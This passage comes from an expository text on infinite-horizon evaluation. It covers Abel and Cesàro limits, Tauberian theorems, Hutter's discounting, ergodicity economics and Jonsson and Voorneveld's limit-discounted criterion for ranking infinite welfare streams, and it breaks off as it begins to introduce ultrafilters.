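On the first machine, P's score is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + ... = 2/3, and adding the terms in another order does not change it. But P scores higher than Q on the first machine and lower on the second, although description lengths on the two machines never differ by more than one bit. The ranking now depends on an arbitrary choice of weights instead of an arbitrary choice of order. The weights cannot all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights add up to infinity.

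For any two universal machines (machines that can run every program), the program lengths can differ only by a limited amount, but even a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10^30. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that for any computable policy, some reference machine gives that policy a score as close as one likes to the highest that any policy can reach. For example, a machine might have a one-bit program for an environment that gives the full reward to an agent that follows the policy exactly and nothing to any other. If every other environment needs a very long program, this one gets almost all the weight. If the one-bit program instead describes an environment that rewards only agents that depart from the policy, the same policy scores close to 0.

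## When two ways of taking the limit disagree, from 2006

Even when everyone agrees on the order of outcomes, an agent's evaluation can depend on how the limit is taken. One can average the first n rewards and let n grow, or discount future rewards and let the discount factor γ rise to 1. One can find the best plan for each horizon and then let the horizon grow, or look for one plan that does well at every long horizon. When chance is involved, one can average over the possible results first or follow a single run through time.

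### One stream, four limits

As noted earlier, the Cesàro limits of a bounded stream enclose its Abel limits:

lower Cesàro ≤ lower Abel ≤ upper Abel ≤ upper Cesàro.

This is because a discounted score is itself a weighted average of running averages. If A_n is the average of the first n rewards, then

(1 − γ)(u_1 + γu_2 + γ²u_3 + ...) = (1 − γ)²(A_1 + 2γA_2 + 3γ²A_3 + ...),

and the weights (1 − γ)², 2γ(1 − γ)², 3γ²(1 − γ)², ... add up to 1. As γ rises to 1, the weight shifts to later and later averages, so the score ends up within the range in which those averages keep moving. If the running averages converge, the discounted scores must converge to the same number.

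The converse is harder to prove. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood showed that if the discounted scores of a bounded stream converge as γ rises to 1, the running averages converge too. Mathematicians call such results *Tauberian theorems*. A bound on one side is enough, but the result can fail if the stream is unbounded in both directions. For example, the stream −1, 2, −3, 4, ... has the discounted score −(1 − γ)/(1 + γ)², which tends to 0, while its running averages alternate between 1/2 and values near −1/2.

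For a bounded stream, then, the two methods can disagree only when neither converges. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, with steps numbered from 0, the reward is 0 from step k! up to just before step 2k!, for k = 1, 2, 3, and so on, and 1 at all other steps. For example, the reward is 0 at steps 6 to 11, 24 to 47, and 120 to 239. Both upper limits are 1, but the lower Cesàro limit is 1/2 and the lower Abel limit is 3/4.

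When a long run of 0s ends, it makes up half of all the steps so far, so the running average is close to 1/2. Discounting gives the run less weight. If the run starts at step N and ends just before step 2N, its share of the total weight is γ^N − γ^(2N). With s = γ^N, this is s − s², which is at most 1/4. The other runs are either much shorter or much later, so they carry little weight.

Bishop and colleagues turn such streams into decision processes with infinitely many states, in which the agent moves through states 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the state determines the reward. Suppose the agent could instead choose a steady reward of 0.6. Judged by the lower limit of the averages, the steady reward is better, since 0.6 is more than 1/2. But for every γ close enough to 1, the stream has a discounted score above 0.7, so a patient enough discounter prefers the stream. Letting γ approach 1 therefore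 does not always lead to the policy with the best average reward.

### Reward so far and reward to come

One can also look far ahead by keeping the discount fixed and moving the present to later and later dates. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives each date i a positive weight w_i. The weights never increase and have a finite total. From step k, the agent values its future at

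(w_k·r_k + w_(k+1)·r_(k+1) + ...)/(w_k + w_(k+1) + ...),

where r_i is the reward at step i. Call this the *forward value* at step k. Hutter proved that if the running average of a bounded stream converges, and its forward value also converges as k grows, the two limits are equal.

The theorem makes no assumption about the environment that produces the rewards, so the environment need not be an MDP and the agent's mistakes may be irreversible. Hutter considers this important because real agents cannot observe everything and can suffer permanent losses, such as losing an arm.

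Whether one limit guarantees the other depends on the *effective horizon*, the number of steps after k needed to use up half of the remaining weight.

| Weight of step i | Effective horizon at step k | If the running average converges, must the forward value? | If the forward value converges, must the running average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ^i | constant (14 steps for γ = 0.95) | no | yes |
| 1/(i(i + 1)) | k | yes | yes |
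| 1/(i ln² i) | about k² | yes | no |

Under geometric discounting, in the first row, even the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, ... has no limiting forward value. Its forward value is 1/(1 + γ) when the next reward is 1 and γ/(1 + γ) when it is 0, or about 0.513 and 0.487 for γ = 0.95. This gap closes as γ rises to 1, but the failure is more serious for a stream with longer and longer runs, such as one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s, and so on. The running average of this stream tends to 1/2. For any fixed γ, however, the runs eventually become much longer than the effective horizon, and the forward value swings between near 1 and near 0. The forward value therefore tends to 1/2 if the date is fixed and γ rises to 1, but has no limit if γ is fixed and the date grows.

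With the weights 1/(i(i + 1)), the effective horizon grows with the date and covers more and more of these runs, so the forward value also tends to 1/2.

The last row of the table shows the opposite failure, in which the forward value can converge when the running average does not. Let the runs have lengths 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on, starting with a 1. As with the doubling runs of jobs earlier, the running average swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. With the weights 1/(i(i + 1)), the next run gets half of the remaining weight, the one after it a quarter, and so on. The forward value is therefore 2/3 at the start of each run of 1s and 1/3 at the start of each run of 0s, so it does not converge either. The weights 1/(i ln² i) give a much longer effective horizon. At step 1,000, it extends to about step 1,000,000, which covers about ten runs. With these weights, the forward value tends to 1/2.

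Linear growth is the boundary because a running average can converge only if the runs become short compared with the date. A horizon that grows at least in proportion to the date then covers many runs, so the forward value converges too. Conversely, the forward value can converge only if the runs become short compared with the horizon. If the horizon grows no faster than the date, the runs also become short compared with the date, so the running average converges. Hutter also proves that neither condition on the horizon can be weakened.

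The requirement that the weights never increase also matters. If the weights were 0 on every step where 1, 0, 1, 0, ... has a 1, the forward value would always be 0, although the average is 1/2. The forward value can differ from the average even when the weights change smoothly. The weights (2 + cos(π√(2i)))/i² change only slightly from one late step to the next, but they rise and fall in time with the runs in the sequence of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, and so on. The forward value tends to 1/2 − 1/π, or about 0.18.

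Hutter recommends weighting the reward at step i by 1/i², which makes an agent look ahead a distance proportional to its age. The agent does not change its plans merely because time passes, since each weight depends on the reward's date rather than on how far away it is. But the weights violate Koopmans's stationarity axiom, because postponing two plans by one step changes the relative weights of their rewards.

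### The lazy agent

Even if the two limits are equal for a single stream, a limit of good plans may not be a good plan. In an example from Hutter, an agent chooses between actions a and b at each step. Action a gives no reward. If the agent first chooses b at step k, it receives a reward of (k − 1)/k then and no other reward at any step.

With a horizon of m steps, the best plan is to wait until step m to choose b. As m grows, the agent waits longer, and in the limit it never chooses b. It then earns nothing, although it could have earned 0.99 by choosing b at step 100.

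Discounting has the same problem. For γ = 0.99, steps 10 and 11 tie as the best time to choose b. For γ = 0.9999, steps 100 and 101 tie. The best time gets later without bound as γ rises to 1, so the limit of these plans never chooses b and also earns nothing.

An agent that always looks two steps ahead does no better. At step k it can get (k − 1)/k now or k/(k + 1) at the next step. The second is larger, so it waits, and at the next step it waits again for the same reason.

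Every plan in this example has a long-run average of 0 because the reward comes only once, so average reward does not penalize waiting forever. It does if the agent instead receives (k − 1)/k at every step from k onwards. For a horizon of 9,999 steps, the best plan is then to switch to b at step 100, which gives an average of about 0.98. As the horizon grows, the best average tends to 1 and the switching date tends to infinity, but the limiting plan never switches and has an average of 0.

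In these examples, the reward depends on the date, so an MDP needs infinitely many states to describe them. Renault (2008) shows in *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* that infinitely many actions can cause the same problem with only three states. At each step in the starting state, the agent receives a reward of 0 and chooses a number α from 0 to 1/2. It then moves with probability α to a state where the reward is 1 forever, and with probability α² to a state where the reward is −1 forever. Otherwise it stays in the starting state.

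If the agent always chooses α = 0.01, it reaches the good state about 99% of the time, and its expected long-run average is 0.98. With α = 0.001, the average is 0.998. Smaller values of α bring the average arbitrarily close to 1, but α = 0 keeps the agent in the starting state forever. No policy achieves an average of 1, because any chance of leaving brings some chance of reaching the bad state. With finitely many states and actions, a Blackwell-optimal policy exists, so policies cannot keep improving in this way without reaching a best one.

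### Plans made for a deadline

When an agent can choose a different plan for each horizon, the average and discounted limits can both exist but differ. Shvartsman (2020) gives an example in *Lack of Equality between Abel and Cesàro Limits in Discrete Optimal Control*. In outline, an agent starts at position 0, chooses a speed from 0 to 1, and moves along a line at that speed forever. Each step costs 1, except steps between positions 1 and 2, which are free.

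- **With a known horizon of T steps**, the agent can choose the speed 2/T. It then spends the second half of the time in the free stretch, so its average cost is about 1/2.
- **With discounting**, an agent at speed y enters the free stretch at time 1/y and leaves it at time 2/y. The stretch gets a weight of s − s², where s = γ^(1/y). The best speed makes s equal to 1/2, so the lowest normalised cost is about 3/4.
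- **With no deadline**, a moving agent eventually leaves the free stretch and a stationary agent never reaches it. Every plan has a long-run average cost of 1.

The same weight, s − s², limited the effect of the 0s in the factorial stream. Here, though, both limits exist. The Hardy–Littlewood theorem does not apply because the best plan changes with T and γ, so the two limits do not belong to a single stream.

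In the full version, Shvartsman smooths the sudden changes in cost and lets the agent adjust its speed near the start. This can bring the two limits as close to 1/2 and 3/4 as desired, and a further change keeps all positions within a bounded range. The example also affects computation. Both limits lie between the optimal values of a linear program and its dual, a second program that normally has the same optimal value. Since the limits differ, these values must differ too.

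Renault separates two questions these cases raise. A problem has a *limit value* if the best average for a known horizon converges as the horizon grows. It has a *uniform value* if, in addition, for every positive margin, a single plan comes within that margin of the best average at all sufficiently long horizons. An agent that does not know how long it will run needs a uniform value. Shvartsman's example has a limit value but no uniform value, because the best plan for any deadline does badly at much later ones.

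If a uniform value exists, the best discounted scores also tend to it. The converse is false. Suppose an agent earns 1/4 at each step until it chooses to leave, and then receives the factorial stream with its 0s and 1s swapped. For γ close to 1, leaving scores at most slightly more than 1/4, so staying forever is nearly optimal and the best discounted score tends to 1/4. But if the agent knows that it has 2k! steps, it can leave at once and average nearly 1/2. The best average for a known horizon keeps swinging between about 1/4 and about 1/2, so no uniform value exists.

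Discounting and known horizons agree if convergence is *uniform*, meaning that one horizon is long enough for every starting state. Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin proved in 1992 that the best averages converge uniformly if and only if the best discounted scores do, and that the limits are then the same. In Shvartsman's example, a system already moving at a speed of 1/1,000 needs 1,000 steps to reach the free stretch and one moving at 1/1,000,000 needs a million, so no single horizon is long enough for every speed. *On an example for the Uniform Tauberian theorem in abstract control systems* (2016) reports that the result extends to general control problems if the agent can always follow one feasible course for a while and then switch to another from the point it has reached.

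### What finitely many states guarantee

In an MDP with finitely many states, the four limits agree for every stationary policy. Bishop and colleagues recall that the best values under the four criteria also agree, even with infinitely many actions. The four limits can differ for other policies, since the agent can follow the factorial stream even in a one-state MDP.

Renault proves that every MDP with finitely many states has a uniform value. An agent with no known deadline can therefore use a single policy to come as close as it likes to the best long-run average. This holds even if the agent receives only imperfect signals about the state, provided it can randomise its actions. With infinitely many actions, however, policies can come arbitrarily close to the best value without any policy reaching it, as the example with α shows.

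Tauberian theorems also help when the transition probabilities are uncertain. In a *robust* MDP, the agent knows only a set of possible probabilities and prepares for the worst of them. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a Tauberian theorem to extend known discounted limits to long finite horizons. The proof covers a wider range of such sets than an earlier result, because the theorem requires only two general properties of the equation that updates the values.

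### Averages over chance and averages along one run

The evaluations so far take the expected reward at each step and then a limit over time. One could also take the limit along each possible run. Even with bounded rewards, a run's average can differ from the expected average. If a coin toss decides whether an agent earns 0 forever or 1 forever, each run averages either 0 or 1, though the expected value of these averages is still 1/2. When gains and losses multiply, the expected total can grow while the total in almost every run shrinks.

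*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) uses the standard example of a gambler who tosses a fair coin again and again. Heads multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The expected factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5% per toss. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10% in two tosses, or about 5% per toss. In the long run, the shares of heads and tails both tend to 1/2, so wealth shrinks at that rate in almost every run. The order of the tosses makes no difference, because the factors can be multiplied in any order.

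A gambler who starts with $100 has an expected wealth of about $13,150 after 100 tosses. With 50 heads and 50 tails, the gambler ends up with 52 cents. Ending with more than $100 takes at least 56 heads, which happens about 14% of the time. Most of the expected wealth comes from runs with around 71 heads, and the chance of getting at least 71 is about 1 in 62,000.

*Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) describes such cases as two limits that do not commute. The average wealth of independent gamblers grows by 5% per toss if their number goes to infinity while the number of tosses stays fixed, but it tends to 0 if the number of tosses goes to infinity while the number of gamblers stays fixed. With a million gamblers, it is practically certain that none is ahead after 10,000 tosses.

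The physicist Ole Peters has built an approach called *ergodicity economics* on this difference. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), he calls a quantity ergodic if its average over time equals its expected value. Changes in the gambler's wealth are not ergodic, but changes in the logarithm of wealth are. Peters argues that an individual should care about growth over time, because an expected value describes what many people would get by pooling their wealth. Pooling does change the result. If three gamblers toss separate coins and share their wealth equally after every toss, their combined wealth grows by about 1.6% per toss along almost every run.

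Peters and Adamou recommend the process that is almost certain, given enough time, to leave the person richer than any alternative would. This is a probabilistic version of overtaking. Like the argument from repeated play in the Pasadena game, it ignores improbable results, however large.

For gains and losses that add up, this criterion agrees with maximising expected wealth. For those that multiply, it agrees with maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. In the example, that expected logarithm falls by about 0.05 per toss, so the gambler should refuse. Peters and Adamou extend this agreement to other kinds of growth. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice under risk, people can have different utility functions for wealth, whereas on the ergodicity reading a person's circumstances determine the function.

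Economists reply that expected utility theory never assumed that expected values describe what happens over time. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, point out that the theory applies to a single choice by a single person, and that expected utility can guide that choice even if nobody receives it. Someone who values each extra dollar equally and faces exactly 100 tosses can accept the gamble knowing that they will probably lose money. Even if such preferences are not sensible, that does not show that the theory contains a mathematical error.

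Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson had earlier objected that maximising growth suits only people with logarithmic utility. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, illustrates this with an investor who divides money between a safe asset and stocks. The growth rule sets the share in stocks equal to their expected return above the safe asset's, divided by the variance of their returns. Under expected utility theory, an investor with a common type of utility function divides that share by a measure of their risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If stocks return 6 percentage points more than the safe asset and have a volatility of 20%, the growth rule puts 150% of the investor's wealth in stocks, using borrowed money. An investor with a risk aversion of 3 would put in 50%.

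Toda grants that this objection will not persuade people who reject expected utility theory. His main complaint is that ergodicity economics makes too few testable predictions. For example, he thinks it does not explain how someone with a changing income should divide money between spending and investment over a lifetime. Peters and Adamou say their theory is testable because it predicts that people will become more cautious when gains and losses multiply instead of adding up.

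A group in Copenhagen tested this by having the same people make 312 choices under each of additive and multiplicative growth. Peters and Adamou cite experiments of this sort as strong evidence that behaviour changes as predicted. Doctor and colleagues question the Copenhagen design because it paid out on only ten randomly chosen rounds and kept the final amount between $0 and about $560, so the growth was not purely additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative gambles were also harder to assess, which could itself have made people more cautious.

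Doctor and colleagues also describe a choice in which the growth rule seems plainly wrong. A person with $10,000 chooses between two processes that run for three rounds. Process A divides their wealth by 1,000 in every round, leaving them with less than a cent. In each round, process B multiplies their wealth by 10 with a probability of 99.99%, and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000. More than 99.9% of the time, B leaves the person with $10 million, yet A has the higher long-run growth rate because B's rare loss is so large. A is likely to finish ahead only over a much longer run. After 50,000 rounds, it would be ahead with a probability of more than 99%.

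## The limit of vanishing discounting and its axioms, 2014–2020

Operations researchers have compared policies by letting the discount vanish since the 1960s. Jonsson and Voorneveld, who circulated the first version of their paper in March 2014, proposed the same method for comparing the welfare of successive generations and asked which principles would justify it. Under their *limit-discounted criterion*, u is at least as good as v if the lower limit of

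(u_1 − v_1) + γ(u_2 − v_2) + γ²(u_3 − v_3) + ...

is at least 0 as γ rises to 1. The Abel limit multiplies such a sum by 1 − γ, which wipes out any finite gain. Here the sum stays as it is, so a single extra unit of welfare counts.

The effect of swapping two terms disappears as γ rises to 1, so the criterion satisfies finite anonymity. For the alternating pair x = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and y = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), the sum is

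1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + ... = 1/(1 + γ), which tends to 1/2.

So x is better than y by exactly 1/2. Lowering one term of x by 1/2 makes the two streams equally good, and lowering it by more makes y better.

### Fair payment for a delay

Since y is x postponed by one period, the 1/2 is the value lost by the delay. Jonsson and Voorneveld turned this into an axiom, the *compensation principle*, under which a stream u with long-run average ū is exactly as good as (ū, u). A society can therefore postpone its whole future by one period without loss if the generation in the new first period gets the long-run average.

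For a constant stream a, a, a, ..., Strong Pareto already requires the compensation for a one-period delay to be a. For x, the principle makes (1/2, x) as good as x, so by Strong Pareto x is better than (0, x), which is y. A stream with only finitely many non-zero terms has an average of 0, so delaying it requires no compensation.

One can derive the average from more familiar axioms by assuming that some compensation is fair. Let u = (a, b, a, b, ...), and suppose that (c, u) is as good as u.

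1. By stationarity, putting c in front of both streams changes nothing, so (c, c, u) is as good as (c, u), and therefore as good as u.
2. The streams (c, c, u) and u differ only in their first two terms, which are c, c in one and a, b in the other.
3. If streams that differ in finitely many places rank by their totals, then 2c = a + b, so c is the average of a and b.

The third step needs *additivity*, the axiom that adding the same stream to two others leaves their ranking unchanged. Finite anonymity implies that (z, 0, 0, ...) is as good as (0, z, 0, ...). Additivity then lets us move an amount z between any two dates of any stream without making it better or worse. Strong Pareto settles the cases where the totals differ.

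The same argument works for any stream that eventually repeats, using as many delays as its cycle has steps. To cover more streams, Jonsson and Voorneveld add a weak form of Brock's cut-off axiom, under which u is at least as good as v overall if u is strictly better at every sufficiently late cut-off. The average is then the only possible fair payment for every stream with a *regular* average, meaning that every long enough window has nearly the same average wherever it starts.

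The stream 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, ... has an average of 1/2 but isn't regular, because it contains arbitrarily long runs of 0s and 1s. The compensation for a delay would be 0 if the stream were sampled only within the runs of 0s, and 1 if it were sampled only within the runs of 1s. The compensation principle nevertheless sets it at 1/2, so for streams like this one the principle goes beyond what the derivation establishes.

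### From delays to other comparisons

Jonsson and Voorneveld's main theorem is that any ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto, additivity and the compensation principle agrees with the limit-discounted criterion on every pair of streams whose difference either has a convergent sum or eventually repeats.

The proof turns every comparison into a question about a delay. Let s be the stream of leads, so that s_T is the total of u − v over the first T periods. Each difference u_T − v_T is the latest lead minus the one before it, so

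u − v = s − (0, s).

Here is the calculation for a stream u that pays 3 every third period and a steady stream v of 1s:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| v | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u − v | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Leads s | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Leads one period later, (0, s) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

By additivity, only differences matter, so u is at least as good as v exactly when s is at least as good as (0, s). The leads average 1, so s is as good as (1, s) by the compensation principle. By Strong Pareto, (1, s) is better than (0, s). Hence s is better than (0, s), and so u is better than v.

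If the 3 instead comes in the second period of each cycle, the leads repeat −1, 1, 0 and average 0, so the streams are equally good, although catching-up cannot compare them. If it comes in the third period, the leads average −1 and the steady stream is better.

In general, u is at least as good as v when the average of u's cumulative lead over v is at least 0. By a theorem that Georg Frobenius proved in 1880, this average equals the limit of the discounted sum of the differences between u and v as discounting vanishes, which is the quantity the limit-discounted criterion uses. If u has a higher long-run average than v, the lead grows without bound and has no average. The proof handles this case with a new stream that matches u until u has built up a lead, then has its later terms lowered just enough to hold that lead steady. The new stream is at least as good as v, and u is better than the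 new stream, so u is better than v.

### Comparison with the older criteria

The limit-discounted criterion, catching-up, overtaking and the criterion of Basu and Mitra all satisfy Strong Pareto, additivity, finite anonymity and stationarity. Jonsson and Voorneveld's table of properties shows three differences:

| | Limit-discounted | Catching-up | Overtaking | Basu–Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows strict verdicts at all late cut-offs | yes | yes | yes | no |
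| Ranks by the sum of the differences when it converges | yes | yes | no | no |
| Satisfies the compensation principle | yes | no | no | no |

The stream 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... and its postponed version separate the criteria in the first two rows. The limit-discounted criterion ranks them equally, as catching-up does, whereas overtaking ranks the first higher. Basu and Mitra's criterion cannot compare them, because the postponed stream is higher in every period after the first but its running total is always lower.

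Whenever one of the three older criteria ranks u at least as high as v, the limit-discounted criterion does too, but it can turn a strict preference into a tie. Suppose u has a 1 in periods 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and a 0 in all others. Compare it with (0, u), the same stream delayed by one period. The running total of u is 1 higher than that of (0, u) in the periods where u has a 1, and equal to it in all others, so catching-up and overtaking both rank u higher. But the average of u is 0, so by the compensation principle the two streams are equally good. Anyone who finds the older criteria's ranking more natural here has a reason to doubt the principle for streams whose rewards become ever rarer.

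### What a ranking can select in a finite decision process

*An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (Jonsson, 2022) applied these ideas to finite MDPs. Its theorems date from a manuscript that reached its main form in December 2020. Average reward ignores any finite loss, and catching-up sometimes selects no policy, so Jonsson asked whether any criterion between these extremes could select different policies from Veinott's average-overtaking criterion.

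His five axioms are Strong Pareto, finite anonymity, stationarity, additivity and the axiom about late cut-offs. Jonsson proved that if a stationary policy is at least as good as every other stationary policy from every starting state under a ranking that satisfies these axioms, it is also optimal among stationary policies under average-overtaking. There may be no such policy under a given ranking, as sometimes happens with catching-up.

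For example, suppose an agent can choose a steady income of 1 per step or a machine that comes with a single payment of c at step 1. The agent tries to start the machine once per step, beginning at step 1, and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. Once started, the machine pays 2 and 0 alternately, beginning at the next step.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward from the machine | c | 1 | 1/2 | 5/4 | 5/8 | 21/16 |
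| Repeating part | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Remainder | c − 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/6 | −1/12 | −1/24 | −1/48 |
| Machine's lead over the steady income | c − 1 | c − 1 | c − 3/2 | c − 5/4 | c − 13/8 | c − 21/16 |

The expected rewards are a repeating sequence plus a remainder with a finite total. From step 2 on, the remainder halves at each step because the chance that the machine has not yet started also halves. Every stationary policy in a finite MDP produces expected rewards of this form. Such a policy uses the same table of transition probabilities at every step, so the expected reward at step t comes from applying that table t − 1 times to the list of rewards. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem on matrices without negative entries, the results approach a repeating cycle exponentially fast.

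The argument about delays uses this structure. If two stationary policies have the same long-run average, their differences cancel over a full common cycle. The lead is then the sum of a repeating sequence and a convergent one, so it stays bounded and has a regular average. As before, additivity implies that u is at least as good as v exactly when s is at least as good as (0, s). By the result on fair payments, s can be at least as good as (0, s) only if the average lead is at least 0, which is Veinott's condition. If the two long-run averages differ, the five axioms imply that the policy with the higher average is better.

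In the example, the machine's lead eventually alternates between values near c − 5/3 and c − 4/3, with an average of c − 3/2. At c = 1.4, the lead alternates between about −0.27 and 0.07, so catching-up selects neither option. The average lead is −0.1, so a ranking that satisfies the five axioms can select the steady income or neither option, but never the machine.

Jonsson also checked whether the theorem needs each axiom. Without finite anonymity, a ranking could discount with a factor of 1/2, which favours the machine at c = 1.4 because it gives larger rewards at the start. Without stationarity, a ranking could compare totals only after even steps, which also favours the machine. Without additivity, it could add up the cubes of the rewards, which puts one reward of 3 above two rewards of 2, since 27 is more than 16. Without Strong Pareto, it could treat all streams as equally good. Jonsson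 could not find a ranking that shows that the cut-off axiom is necessary, so the theorem might hold without it.

### Fixing the whole ranking

The five axioms leave some comparisons unsettled, so Jonsson added two more. One requires the ranking to compare any two streams that stationary policies produce. The other is a continuity condition. If raising the first term of u by any positive amount makes it at least as good as v, then u is at least as good as v without the increase.

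With all seven axioms, the ranking of these streams must agree with average-overtaking, and therefore with the limit-discounted criterion. At c = 1.4, the steady income must now be strictly better than the machine, because the ranking has to compare them and the five axioms exclude the opposite ranking. At c = 3/2, the average lead is 0. Any increase in the payment makes the machine better than the steady income and any reduction makes it worse, so by continuity the two options are equally good.

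The requirement that all streams be comparable covers only those from stationary policies because, as Lauwers showed, nobody can write down a ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto and finite anonymity and compares all streams of 0s and 1s. Jonsson concedes that the two extra axioms are "motivated by necessity rather than some normative or economic reason". He therefore gives a second characterisation, in which Strong Pareto, additivity and the compensation principle alone determine the ranking of streams from stationary policies. This extends his earlier theorem with Voorneveld to streams like the machine's, which never settle into an exact cycle.

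Either set of axioms guarantees that every finite MDP has an optimal stationary policy, because average-overtaking always provides one. But the axioms apply to expected rewards, so they rule out risk aversion. For example, Strong Pareto ranks an even chance of 1 or 4 above a certain 2, because the gamble's expected value is 2.5.

A different set of axioms leads to the long-run average itself. Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, characterises that ranking for streams that have an average, then works out which rankings of all bounded streams satisfy the same axioms. Ranking by the average treats generations impartially and compares any two streams that have averages, but it violates Strong Pareto, because a gain to one generation leaves the average unchanged.

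### Where the criterion gives no verdict

The limit-discounted criterion cannot rank every pair of bounded streams. Jonsson and Voorneveld's counterexample uses the factorial stream a, whose running averages have a lower limit of 1/2 and whose discounted scores have a lower limit of 3/4, while both upper limits are 1. The question is whether a payment of r makes up for delaying this stream by one period. The discounted lead of a over (r, a) is the discounted score of a, minus r, so it keeps oscillating between values near 3/4 − r and 1 − r as γ rises to 1.

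| Payment r | Limit-discounted criterion | Average-overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/2 | a is better | a is better |
| above 1/2, up to 3/4 | a is better | not comparable |
| above 3/4, below 1 | not comparable | not comparable |
| 1 or more | (r, a) is better | (r, a) is better |

At r = 1, the lower limit of the discounted lead of (r, a) over a is 0, so the payment is just large enough to count as full compensation. The compensation principle does not help in any of these cases, because a has no long-run average.

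In a finite MDP, only a nonstationary policy can produce such a stream. Jonsson says he could not determine whether his theorem on the five axioms still holds in finite MDPs when the comparison includes all policies.

With infinitely many states, a stationary policy can produce the factorial stream, and the theorem fails. Both criteria satisfy the five axioms, but if an agent must choose between a and (0.6, a), the limit-discounted criterion selects a, while average-overtaking selects neither.

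Jonsson proved a result in the opposite direction that does hold for MDPs of any size. It assumes a stronger compensation principle, under which compensation equal to the upper limit of the running averages is always enough. If a ranking satisfies this principle, Strong Pareto and additivity, then every policy that is optimal under average-overtaking is also optimal under that ranking. An infinite MDP, however, may have no policy that is optimal under average-overtaking.

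### Is this enough in practice?

Ben West wrote about an early version of Jonsson's work in a forum post, *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*. West considers the work important because earlier criteria left simple pairs of streams unranked, and there was no reason to think that a decision-maker would never face them. The limit-discounted criterion also leaves some pairs unranked, but it ranks all streams from stationary policies in finite MDPs, and West suggests that these may be the only ones we need to compare in practice. For instance, a brain has finitely many neurons, so a person may be able to be in only finitely many states. West says that this argument is not Jonsson's.

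The argument shows that a stationary policy can describe the behaviour of a person with finitely many possible states, including all memories. But the theorem also requires the world whose welfare we are adding up to have finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, and a population that spreads forever has no limit on its number of states.

West's main worry is that rewards in an MDP are fixed, while we may learn that we misjudged them, for example by discovering that insects are more conscious than we thought. A commenter suggested including the agent's beliefs about the rewards in the state. But beliefs can usually take infinitely many values, so the resulting model need not be a finite MDP.

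West also hoped that this criterion or a similar one could compare any two streams that a computer program can generate. The limit-discounted criterion cannot, because it does not compare the factorial stream a with (0.9, a), and a short program can generate both. A commenter on the post offered a proof that no algorithm could make all such comparisons and respect Pareto. West later reported that the proof was wrong but that someone on a mathematics site had supplied another, for streams of whole numbers.

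Any program defines a stream with a 1 at the step when the program halts and a 0 at every other step. By Strong Pareto, this stream is better than 0, 0, 0, ... if the program ever halts. If it never halts, the two streams are identical. An algorithm that could always compare the two streams could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

### People without dates, and the far future

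In the discussion, a commenter objected that the criterion depends on order, and gave the example of reordering 1, 0, 1, 0, ... as 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, .... The commenter argued that the method suits moments of time but not infinitely many people with no clear order. West replied that indifference to every reordering would conflict with Pareto, which he preferred to keep.

That reply is correct about full anonymity, but it does not fully answer the objection. As Askell pointed out, the criterion also violates permutation invariance, which is compatible with Strong Pareto. Using the order of the periods works only if the people in each period have a well-defined total welfare to serve as u_t.

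Another commenter objected that the criterion ignores the far future. With a given discount factor and bounded welfare, for any chosen amount there is a date after which all welfare together counts for less than that amount. A tiny early difference could then decide between two streams even if they differed greatly forever after that date. Economists call this a *dictatorship of the present*. West's overview, *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, defines it as there being a time after which changes in welfare don't matter, and Lauwers confirms that ordinary discounting has this defect.

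West accepted the charge until Jonsson pointed out that it applies only to a fixed discount factor. For example, one stream might yield 1 per step for 1,000 steps and then nothing, while another yields nothing for 1,000 steps and then 0.01 per step forever. At γ = 0.999, the first has the higher discounted sum, about 632 against 3.7. The second overtakes it once γ exceeds about 0.99999, and its advantage then grows without limit as γ rises to 1. The commenter fixed γ and then looked for a date beyond which outcomes matter little, whereas the criterion fixes the streams and then lets γ rise. Under the criterion, a small permanent gain therefore outweighs any finite loss, so a critic would have better grounds for saying that it gives the near future too little weight.

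## Forcing a verdict with ultrafilters and hyperreal numbers, from 2011

Many criteria leave some pairs of streams unranked because a running total or an average keeps oscillating. An ultrafilter settles every such case by fixing in advance which dates count. The ultrafilter and the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities, together give every stream, even 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., an exact total. That total depends on the order of the terms and sometimes on the choice of ultrafilter.

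### Large and small sets of positions

An *ultrafilter* on the positions 1, 2, 3, ... sorts every set of positions into large or small by four rules:

- The empty set is small.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- The positions that two large sets have in common form a large set.
- For every set, either it or its complement is large.

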